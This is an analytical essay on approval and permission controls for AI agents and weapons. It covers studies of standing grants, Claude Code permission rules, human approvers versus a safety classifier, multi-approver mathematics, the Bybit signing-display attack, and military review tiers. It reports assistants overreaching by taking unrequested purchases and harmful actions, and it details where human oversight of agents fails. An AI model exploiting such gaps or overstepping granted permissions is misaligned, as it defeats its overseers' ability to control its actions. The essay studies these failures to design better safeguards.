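A company or an army can employ specialists to write standing grants, but most people who use agents will have to write their own. Yan's study, run in August 2026, had 113 people supervise an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which overreached. It also tested whether standing grants protect people, by comparing three groups. One group approved every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending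 money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of requests but didn't reliably reduce the total time.

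The main reason is that participants hardly ever gave a standing grant. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the assistant is about to act. Of the 148 overreach actions the assistant carried out in this group, participants approved 133 at that point, and the other 15 went ahead under an "allow" rule.

People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Part of this gap could arise because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so received no request. But if every action blocked by "never" counts as a refusal, the approval rate is still 58%. Setting rules may have made people less suspicious of the remaining requests, although Yan's experiment can't show why the rates differed.

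People were reluctant to decide in advance partly because the categories were vague. "Never spend money" would have blocked a ride to the airport that the participant had requested, while "Allow" would have let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass and $12 travel insurance that nobody had asked for. A $20 limit would have stopped the lounge pass but not the insurance, whereas a list of permitted purchases could have stopped both. The experiment gave people no way to make a grant precise, so it is evidence against coarse rules more than against standing grants in general.

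Coarseness wasn't the only problem. Every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of them without blocking any legitimate action. But the 35 people in the group didn't know in advance which requests they would receive, and only 10 chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". People also changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 requests they received for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

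The study is limited because it simulated one day, with no real money or data at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had finished, although the original sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, which suggests that asking people how safe they feel is a poor way to evaluate a permission system.

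Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover before they choose it. Software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions. For example, if someone keeps approving messages to the same colleague, it could suggest allowing messages to that colleague only. This would make it easy to build a good list of permitted targets, provided the earlier approvals were careful.

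### How permissions spread

People who write standing grants often make them very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Such a rule permits almost any action, including deleting files or sending data elsewhere, even though it appears to name only one.

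Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. The share of users who gave nearly unlimited permission was therefore either 48% or about 24%. Either way, Anthropic describes this share as growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

Users often took other shortcuts too, even though they were programmers, who should understand better than most people what a shell command can do. About 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

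People probably write broad rules because they write them when a prompt has interrupted their work, and a broad rule prevents more interruptions than a narrow one. If a rule is too narrow, they find out within minutes from another prompt, but they have no regular occasion to reconsider a rule that is too broad, so it can stay in place until something goes wrong. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

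An expiry date would give people an occasion to review a standing grant, though they may renew it as carelessly as they wrote it. Showing them what the agent did under the old grant would help. If the logistics agent had a grant for 200 suppliers and used 12 in a month, the supply officer could renew it for those 12 and require live approval for orders to anyone else. It would help even more if the duty officer, who receives the agent's requests at two in the morning, could not widen the grant.

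## Live approval by several people

When the logistics agent proposes an action outside its standing grant, people have to decide whether to approve it, sometimes at two in the morning. How much their approval protects anyone depends on both their judgment and the procedure for presenting the request to them.

### One approval, step by step

Take the proposal to cut a battalion's communications because the enemy has captured one of its radios. Suppose the rules require three approvers, including one outside the general's command.

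The agent has to specify the exact action before anyone reviews it. Otherwise, three officers could approve isolating a unit and leave the agent to pick which one. Similarly, the senior officials who approved the escort drone for service never approved a particular strike. To tie the approval to the action, UT Austin's software computes a digest of the intent, a short code that changes if any part of the intent changes. In the grade-publishing exercise, one score changes after approval. The course, assignment and number of students stay the same, so a person could easily miss the change, but the digest no longer matches.

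The approvers need to see the action's effects in words they understand. A list of 400 radio keys is exact, but an officer can't tell from it that a whole battalion will lose radio contact. The screen should show how many people will lose contact, where they are, how long the cut will last and who can reverse it. These facts should come from records outside the agent's control.

Software has to confirm that the approvers are three different people with the right authority. Otherwise, an aide who holds three officers' credentials could sign three times. A rule should also determine who the approvers are, because a general who could pick any three officers might pick his friends.

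Each approver should decide before seeing the others' decisions. If the second officer sees that a colleague has already approved, he or she may assume that the colleague checked. A refusal also has to end the request. Otherwise, the general's staff can take it to one officer after another until one signs.

The software rechecks the conditions just before execution, but they can still change between the check and the action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* therefore requires the check and the action to happen as one indivisible operation. Under its design, any change to the rules or the recorded evidence also cancels the approval. That may be too strict for a war, where the battalion's position changes every few minutes. Rechecking only the facts that could have altered the decision would be more practical, provided that the approvers saw the list of those facts.

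An approval should work only once. Otherwise, after a technician restores the link, the agent could use the same three signatures to cut the battalion off again. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a paper by company researchers, tested this rule with an example money transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use the same approval arrived together, and exactly one succeeded. The test used a small demonstration program, so it shows that the rule can be implemented, not that a deployed system would be secure.

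Unused approvals have to expire, or a general could collect signatures while things are calm and use them later in a coup. With several approvers, the fifteen-minute window in UT Austin's design should start at the first signature, so that no approval is more than fifteen minutes old when the agent acts. Approvers should also be able to withdraw their consent until the agent acts.

UT Austin's rule never treats silence as permission. If an approver doesn't answer, the software stops and returns the reason, the current state of the system and a new proposed intent, so the next decision can be quick. An emergency route can exist, but it needs stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards. After any execution, the software records what actually happened, because the agent's own report isn't evidence.

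### What the Bybit signers saw

According to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. The theft succeeded even though Bybit kept the assets in an offline ("cold") wallet and at least three people had to sign each transaction, which they did through a web application called Safe{Wallet}.

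Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain how the attackers altered this application after breaking into a developer's computer. The altered code behaved normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer opened a transaction from the cold wallet, it did the following:

1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction, a routine internal transfer.
2. It replaced the details with an operation that would give the attackers control of the wallet.
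3. It sent this operation to the signer's own device for a signature.
4. It put the genuine details back on the web page and kept the signature for the other operation.

According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said that all the signers saw the same false display, which showed the correct address. The malicious code was gone from the application two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025) in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, so anyone who checked the site later would not have found it.

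The signers' one other source of information was their signing devices, which received the real operation. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, an analyst at the firm Chainalysis says they approved it without verifying the full details there. But Rivas and colleagues point out that those details are hard to read. The main clue was a field that had changed from 0 to 1, which meant that the wallet would run code from elsewhere with the wallet's own authority. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type in January, so even a signer who noticed the 1 might have accepted it.

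The signatures were technically sound, and each one matched the exact operation the wallet executed. The failure was in the display, so more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same web page.

Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals, but it probably didn't monitor the developer's computer or the web application. Rivas and colleagues suggest two better protections. A simpler wallet could have allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can display in plain words. An internal service could also have compared each signed transaction with fixed policies before execution. The attackers were able to submit the signatures themselves because Bybit's system accepted them from anyone who had them.

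For the logistics agent, the server that controls the radio keys should itself produce the description of each request, from the same data it will execute. At least one approver should read that description on equipment that neither the agent's developers nor the general's staff can change. The server should refuse any operation it can't describe.

### How often people stop a dangerous request

Even with an accurate display, people often approve things they shouldn't. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A research company had recruited them for a coding study, in which they approved or refused a coding agent's commands in an artificial environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the displayed text of one request with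 a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that one stopped and the other allowed, from which one can work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
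| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% after fifty requests, while the classifier's stayed flat throughout a session. Fatigue or habit probably caused the drop, but testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the group that got that far may have included a larger share of careless people.

In ordinary use of Claude Code, users similarly reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. These rates don't measure how often people catch unsafe actions, since most single actions are probably safe and people may reject a plan because they would rather do the work another way. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one command out of hundreds. An army could therefore ask its approvers to review the plan for isolating a battalion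 before the exact action. The action would still need its own approval, because the same plan could permit several targets.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to military approval. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code and faced no consequences for mistakes. They also differed from trained officers who get three grave requests a week. Training and responsibility should make officers more careful, but officers who almost never see a wrong request may stop expecting one. The published results also omit how many sound commands either side refused, so we can't tell which made better decisions overall.

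Among real work sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of human approval.

An army should measure how well its own officers catch false requests. It could occasionally insert some that can't execute, as the experiment did, and count how many the officers stop. This would also give them practice at refusing.

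### What a second and third approver add

Suppose each approver independently catches a share d of wrong actions. If all three have to consent, a wrong action goes ahead only when all three miss it, so together they catch

1 − (1 − d)³

With d at 13.6%, this is about 35%. If only two of the three have to consent, stopping the action takes at least two refusals, and the catch rate is

3d² − 2d³

which is about 5%. Three people who decide by majority would therefore catch fewer wrong actions than one person alone.

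Majority voting exaggerates whatever the individuals tend to do. If each one usually misses the problem, the majority will miss it even more often. The effect reverses when individuals catch more than half:

| Each approver catches | Two of three must consent | All three must consent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 14% |
| 13.6% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

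Fatigue can cancel the benefit of adding approvers. Three approvers who each catch 5%, like the testers late in their sessions, together catch 14%, which is less than the 17% that one approver catches at the early rate. Requiring three signatures might also make each person less careful, because each expects the other two to look. If that lowered the individual rate from 13.6% to less than about 4.8%, three approvers together would catch less than one approver working alone.

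Requiring everyone's consent also blocks more sound actions. In Yan's study, people asked to approve every action refused about 6% of the required ones. If three approvers each refused sound actions at that rate, independently of one another, a unanimity rule would block 17% of them, compared with 1% under a two-of-three rule.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed this tradeoff for organisations that choose between good and bad projects. If each of n members approves a project with probability a, and the organisation needs at least k approvals, it accepts the project with probability

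h(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) · aʲ · (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The value of a is higher for good projects than for bad ones. Raising k lowers the chance of accepting either kind. They found that an organisation should require more than a majority when bad projects are the larger concern overall and its members are more likely to approve a bad project than to refuse a good one.

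Approvers who miss 86.4% of wrong actions and refuse 6% of sound ones fit the second condition. Whether wrong actions are the larger concern depends on the stakes. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, requiring all three approvals instead of two is worthwhile when a wrong action would lose more than about 520 times what a sound one gains. Cutting off a loyal battalion during a coup could easily exceed that threshold, but rerouting a convoy or intercepting a missile probably wouldn't.

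Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees, where everyone reviews a project at once, with hierarchies, where each level sees only what the level below approved. A three-level hierarchy accepts the same projects as a committee of three that requires unanimity, but it can need fewer reviews because a project stops at the first refusal. With approvers as lenient as these, a sound action would still need 2.8 reviews on average instead of three, and the reviews would take up to three times as long. Asking all three at once is better for an urgent action, and it also makes it easier to hide their decisions from one another.

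In what they call a polyarchy, a project needs only one approval, and a refused project moves on to the next reviewer. The same thing happens when the general's staff can keep asking different officers. If each officer catches 13.6% of wrong actions and the staff can ask three, the officers together stop about one wrong action in 400. Even officers who each catch 90% would together stop only 73%.

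### When approvers make the same mistake

These calculations assume that approvers make mistakes independently. Suppose each of three approvers catches half of all wrong requests. If their mistakes are independent, requiring all three to approve catches 88%. But half the wrong requests might contain an obvious error that all three notice, while the other half rest on a false report that all three believe. The three together then catch only 50%, the same as each alone. At Bybit, the false display deceived every signer.

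In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' mistakes also overlapped somewhat with the classifier's. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, probably because some commands were harder for both to recognise. Requiring consent from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have risen to 90.5%. A person who reviews only what a classifier has passed may therefore catch a much smaller share than tests on ordinary requests suggest.

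Giving approvers different sources of information helps more than adding approvers. For the captured radio, one approver could call the unit that reported the loss, another could check the network's register, and the outsider could check where the battalion is. If one officer learned that no radio was missing, two who didn't know could outvote that officer under a two-of-three rule, but a unanimity rule would let the officer stop the action alone. Approvers could also discuss their reasons after deciding separately. Sah and Stiglitz's model leaves out this discussion because its members send only a yes or a no.

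Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act prohibits acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces from a camera, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article applies to these systems from 2 December 2027.

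The word "separately" means that one officer cannot simply countersign another's decision, but the two can still look at the same poor photograph. Under an explanatory recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both may belong to the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. This is reasonable for catching a false match, but it offers less protection when the organisation wants to find someone it has no right to pursue.

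The requirement also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A government can therefore pass a law that removes the second check in the areas where it has the most power over people.

### Approvers who have to refuse a superior

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation wants the same thing and differs only in judgment. A general planning a coup wants something else, and he may be able to make approvers consent to an order they know is wrong. Protection then depends on how many people's approval he has to obtain through loyalty, bribery, threats or stolen credentials.

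If an action needs k consents from n approvers, he has to capture k of them to force it through. Someone who wants to block a sound action needs n − k + 1:

| Rule | People needed to force an action through | People needed to block one |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |

Suppose each of three approvers has a 10% chance of being under the general's control, and any approver he doesn't control would recognise and refuse his order. If those chances are independent, he has a 2.8% chance of getting approval when two of the three must agree, and a 0.1% chance when all three must. If all three always obey the same superior, who has a 10% chance of being under the general's control, his chance is 10% under either rule, and it is 100% if the general is that superior.

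A requester who controls the office that appoints an approver doesn't need to control the approver directly. If an officer refused, he could transfer them and submit the request again to their replacement. The approvers should therefore come from institutions whose members are appointed by different authorities, and a replacement shouldn't be able to vote on a request that a predecessor refused. It also matters who can promote, pay or arrest the approvers.

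An outsider may be worse at spotting technical errors and still be the most valuable approver. Suppose two officers under the general each catch half of the agent's mistakes and none of the general's corrupt orders, while an official from another ministry catches 10% of the mistakes and 60% of the corrupt orders. If approval must be unanimous, adding the official raises the share of mistakes caught from 75% to only 77.5%, but raises the share of corrupt orders caught from zero to 60%. Someone who tested approvers only on mistakes might therefore leave the official out.

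If approval must be unanimous, an enemy can stop an action by killing one approver or jamming their communications. Even in peacetime, if each of three approvers can be reached within fifteen minutes 90% of the time, all three can be reached that quickly only 73% of the time. Giving each approver an equally reachable deputy from the same institution raises this to 97% and still requires three consents. The deputy should act only when the approver can't be reached, and never after the approver has refused.

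### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military uses a two-person rule around nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) aims to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon or a critical part. In missile silos, equipment helps enforce the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives the example of two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

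The second person has to be able to recognise a mistake. The U.S. Air Force requires both members of a team to have a reliability certificate and nuclear safety training, to know the rules for the task, and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Its *DAFI91-101* (2020) requires them to repeat the training every fifteen months and score at least 80% on a closed-book test. Two-person teams install the seals that reveal tampering, but other people store and account for the unused seals. An army could similarly separate the office that issues approval credentials from the people who use them.

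A person alone in a restricted area with the opportunity to tamper with a weapon violates the two-person rule, even if they do nothing. The equivalent for the logistics agent would be to report any moment when one officer holds two approvers' credentials, without waiting for a suspicious order. The 2013 instruction allows an exception when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon, but it explicitly excludes war plan exercises.

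The rule protects against a rogue officer or a single person's mistake, but it doesn't give anyone a veto over the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president alone can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, and military advisers have to transmit and implement the order. The 2020 *Defense Primer* adds that the president doesn't need their agreement or that of Congress. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorised launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

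An army that copied only the two keys would have the same gap, because once two officers confirmed that the order to silence the battalion came from the general, they would have a duty to carry it out. To protect the legislature, at least one approver needs the legal right to refuse a genuine order, and the radio server has to treat that refusal as final.

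## Tiers in weapons review and strike approval

The two officers who turn their keys in a missile silo confirm that an order is genuine, but they don't judge the choice of target. Armed forces leave more room for judgment with conventional weapons and divide it between two decisions. Officials approve a type of weapon, such as an armed drone that escorts convoys, before it enters service. Commanders later approve the strikes it carries out.

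### What each decision can catch

People who review a type of weapon have months to work, with test results and access to its engineers. They can find that its sensors mistake ambulances for trucks, that an enemy could take over its radio link, or that an operator has no way to stop it. But they can't know who will be near a particular target at the time of a strike.

The officer who approves a strike may know that, but has only minutes and can't find a software fault by looking at a map. If the drone misidentifies certain vehicles, every officer who trusts its display will make the same mistake.

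The costs differ too. If a review costs $5 million and the army then uses the weapon 10,000 times, the review adds $500 to each use. An army can therefore afford a thorough review, and it needs one because a missed fault can recur in every use.

Neither weapons review nor strike approval does much by itself to stop an illegitimate order. A reliable, lawful drone can still attack a loyal battalion, and a strike approver who has to obey the general ordering the attack will allow it. Reviewers could help by refusing to approve any weapon that lets one person remove the other approvers.

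### Estimating the harm from a strike

Before a strike, US forces estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. The method is public in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a released instruction. It rests on five questions:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or hazards, such as a chemical plant, within range of the weapon's effects?
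3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

An analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilians or civilian structures inside it. The area's radius allows for the weapon's effects and for errors in aiming and in locating the target. If there are none inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level, where tighter assumptions about the weapon usually shrink the area.

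Suppose the drone's target is an ammunition store 70 metres from a farmhouse. The real radii are in restricted tables, so these are invented:

| Level | Assumption about the weapon | Radius | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory | 600 m | High |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | 250 m | High |
| 3 | The chosen weapon and its fuze | 120 m | High |
| 4 | A fuze that delays the explosion until the warhead is underground or inside the target | 40 m | Low |

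The method supports this strike only with the delayed fuze, because the low estimate depends on that fuze. If the farmhouse were 30 metres away, the analyst would go on to Level 5 and estimate casualties from data on how many people are likely to be there. Targets that serve both military and civilian purposes always go to Level 5.

Applying the levels is like redesigning an action so that it qualifies for a lower tier. But each level adds restrictions on how the crew may attack, and the Joint Chiefs note that these can raise the risk to the crew and the mission. For example, a buried warhead may fail to destroy the store.

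A strike with a low estimate can still hurt people. At the first three levels, the radius marks the distance at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of serious wounds. If twenty people stood just outside it and each had a 9% chance, a strike rated low would seriously injure about two of them on average. The tables round the radii up, which provides some margin.

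### From the estimate to an approver

Under the instruction, the president or the defense secretary sets the thresholds and chooses the approvers for each operation. If they don't set thresholds, the regional or functional commander can. The instruction doesn't tie each level to a rank, so a colonel could approve a strike in one war that would need a general's approval in another, even if the estimate were the same.

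If the casualty estimate at Level 5 exceeds the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the target becomes "5-High". All 5-High targets count as sensitive and go through a separate procedure called Sensitive Target Approval and Review.

Targets can also be sensitive for reasons that a casualty estimate doesn't measure, such as political consequences or effects across a border. A strike on a raised canal may need the same review because it could cause flooding and other environmental damage, even if the estimate is low.

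This works like rating an action by its highest single score, since a low casualty figure can't offset a grave political risk. Likewise, a large target normally takes the rating of its highest-rated aimpoint. If a site has three aimpoints that rate 2 Low, 3 Low and 4 Low, the whole site rates 4 Low, so dividing it into aimpoints doesn't lower its rating.

The staff officer's draft tiers had no equivalent of the sensitive category. An analyst would estimate zero casualties from cutting a battalion's communications. A rule that classified any action against a domestic institution as sensitive would have sent the order to cut communications to approvers outside the general's command, regardless of the casualty estimate.

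### The casualty cut-off value

The cut-off value is the highest estimate of civilian casualties at which a commander with ordinary authority can approve a strike. If the value is five, a strike estimated to cause six casualties needs approval from a higher authority.

The numbers have varied widely. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that air commanders in the invasion of Iraq had needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than fifty such strikes, and he approved them all. In April 2016, USA Today reported that the rules for some areas in the war against Islamic State allowed for ten civilian casualties.

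Rumsfeld's record could mean that his approval was a formality, or that commanders had already dropped or redesigned the strikes they expected him to refuse.

The Joint Chiefs dropped the cut-off value from their targeting doctrine in 2018. One argument for dropping it is that the law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Five casualties might be proportionate when the target is a missile about to hit a city but would be excessive when it is one rifleman, and a fixed number doesn't reflect that difference. Officers may also start to treat the number as an allowance and assume that any strike below it is acceptable. An enemy who learns the number also knows how many civilians to keep near a target.

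The argument for keeping a numerical threshold is that it is hard to dispute. Without one, the commander who wants the strike also has to judge whether it is grave enough to refer to a superior, and an investigator can't easily show afterwards that this judgment was wrong. Officers in different units can also apply a number consistently.

Most of the objections are to using the number as permission. An army could use it only as a trigger for referral, so that an estimate above five always goes to a higher commander and an estimate below five still needs a judgment about proportionality. This seems better than either extreme, though it would take training and discipline to keep commanders from treating the number as an allowance again.

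A cut-off for each strike also does not account for casualties that add up across strikes. If the cut-off is ten, 100 strikes estimated at nine casualties each could cause 900, and none would go to a higher commander because of its casualty estimate. A rolling total of estimated casualties would detect this.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method assumes the weapon works as designed. It doesn't count secondary explosions, which are likely at an ammunition store, or people whose presence nobody could predict, such as a family driving past.

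The largest omission concerns the first of the five questions. The Joint Chiefs write in a footnote that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. The analyst has to confirm that someone has identified the target, but isn't responsible for the identification. The analyst can therefore correctly estimate the collateral damage from a strike on the wrong building.

Even a low rate of misidentification can cause more civilian deaths than the analyst estimates for all strikes combined. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes with an estimated 0.1 civilian deaths each, or 100 in total. If 2% of the strikes hit a misidentified house and kill eight civilians each, those 20 strikes kill 160, and the total is about 258. Calculating blast radii more precisely would hardly change that total, but checking each identification against a second, independent source could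 reduce it.

Estimates also go out of date. The earlier version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), required commands to ensure that imagery was no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 instruction, an analyst who lacks imagery from the past 90 days must present the added risk to the commander. This rule is more flexible, but it relies on a commander in a hurry to take the warning seriously.

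When time is short, a forward observer or an aircrew can make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode and advise commanders to have a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. The method also doesn't limit the right of self-defence, and commanders can widen that exception by relabelling strikes as self-defence.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

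The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. A rifle passes even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it, while a weapon that nobody could aim at a military target would fail. Article 36 lets each country choose its own reviewers and doesn't require it to publish the results.

The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol. It reviews weapons under its own policies, and the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The review covers domestic and international law. It also applies to modifications, which matters for weapons that change through software.

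### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 adds a stricter tier for some of these weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials at two points, unless an exemption applies:

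| Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Under Secretary for Policy |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

All three have to agree each time. At the first point, they check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check that tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, have shown that the weapon works and its operators understand it. They also have to verify that someone will monitor the weapon in service.

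Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets. They make sense because an officer may not have time to approve each interception, and because a mistake is less likely to kill someone. A mistake can still be deadly if the weapon targets a friendly aircraft, which is also equipment.

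The escort drone's tier depends on how the army intends to use it. It doesn't need the review if an operator picks each target, and probably doesn't if an operator supervises it as it shoots down drones attacking a crewed convoy. If it can select enemy soldiers as targets by itself, all three officials have to approve it.

Intended use is a weak basis for a tier, because a weapon can do more than its owner intends. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan points out that some fielded weapons are technically able to act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. To guard against this, the directive requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding, and bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon outside its exemption without the senior approvals.

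An approved autonomous weapon doesn't need an officer's consent for every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which can mean deciding when and where to use the weapon. This amounts to standing permission with limits on time and place, because the weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else stop or request human input.

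The directive also covers much less than someone worried about coups might expect from its title. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that isn't a weapon system. A logistics agent that can cut a battalion off from the network would need no approval under the directive.

### Waivers and notice to Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials in the table can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. An ordinary approval requires the consent of three officials, while a waiver requires only a request from one official and the Deputy Secretary's agreement. If one under secretary refused to approve a weapon, a colleague could therefore request a waiver. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply.

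It is hard to tell how often the department has required the senior review. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had or was developing these weapons. Its summary includes no count of reviews or waivers. A low count, if one were published, could mean either that the department built few such weapons or that it classified most of them as exempt.

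The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver is expected to last. The requirement also covers waivers under any directive that replaces this one.

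Other laws require notice within 30 days of a change to the directive and an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these requirements lets Congress veto a waiver, and a weapon could be in use for a month before the committees learn of its waiver. Still, having to describe the urgent need in writing may discourage officials from making one up.

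### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by 3 September. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it also calls for annual reviews and for weapons that respect the chain of command. The chain-of-command requirement would stop a drone from acting on its own but not from obeying a general who is planning a coup.

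A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would protect soldiers and allies if a faster process shortened testing or left commanders less able to exercise judgment.

Public reports as of early December 2026 don't show whether the department has issued the revision, so it is unknown whether any tier, exemption or approver has changed. On 24 July, Tan described the revision as pending. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December about plans for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems, but did not mention a new directive. The department could have sent Congress the required notice of a change without making it public.

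Congress might settle some of this by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's bill that would write the existing review process into statute, so the executive branch couldn't change it alone. The bill would also require records of how weapons select targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), negotiators were still working on a compromise in mid-November, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't enact one by 3 January 2027.

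The department's approach to a related class of weapons, those that stop drones, suggests what faster approval could look like. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo under which legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must weigh the danger of delay, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

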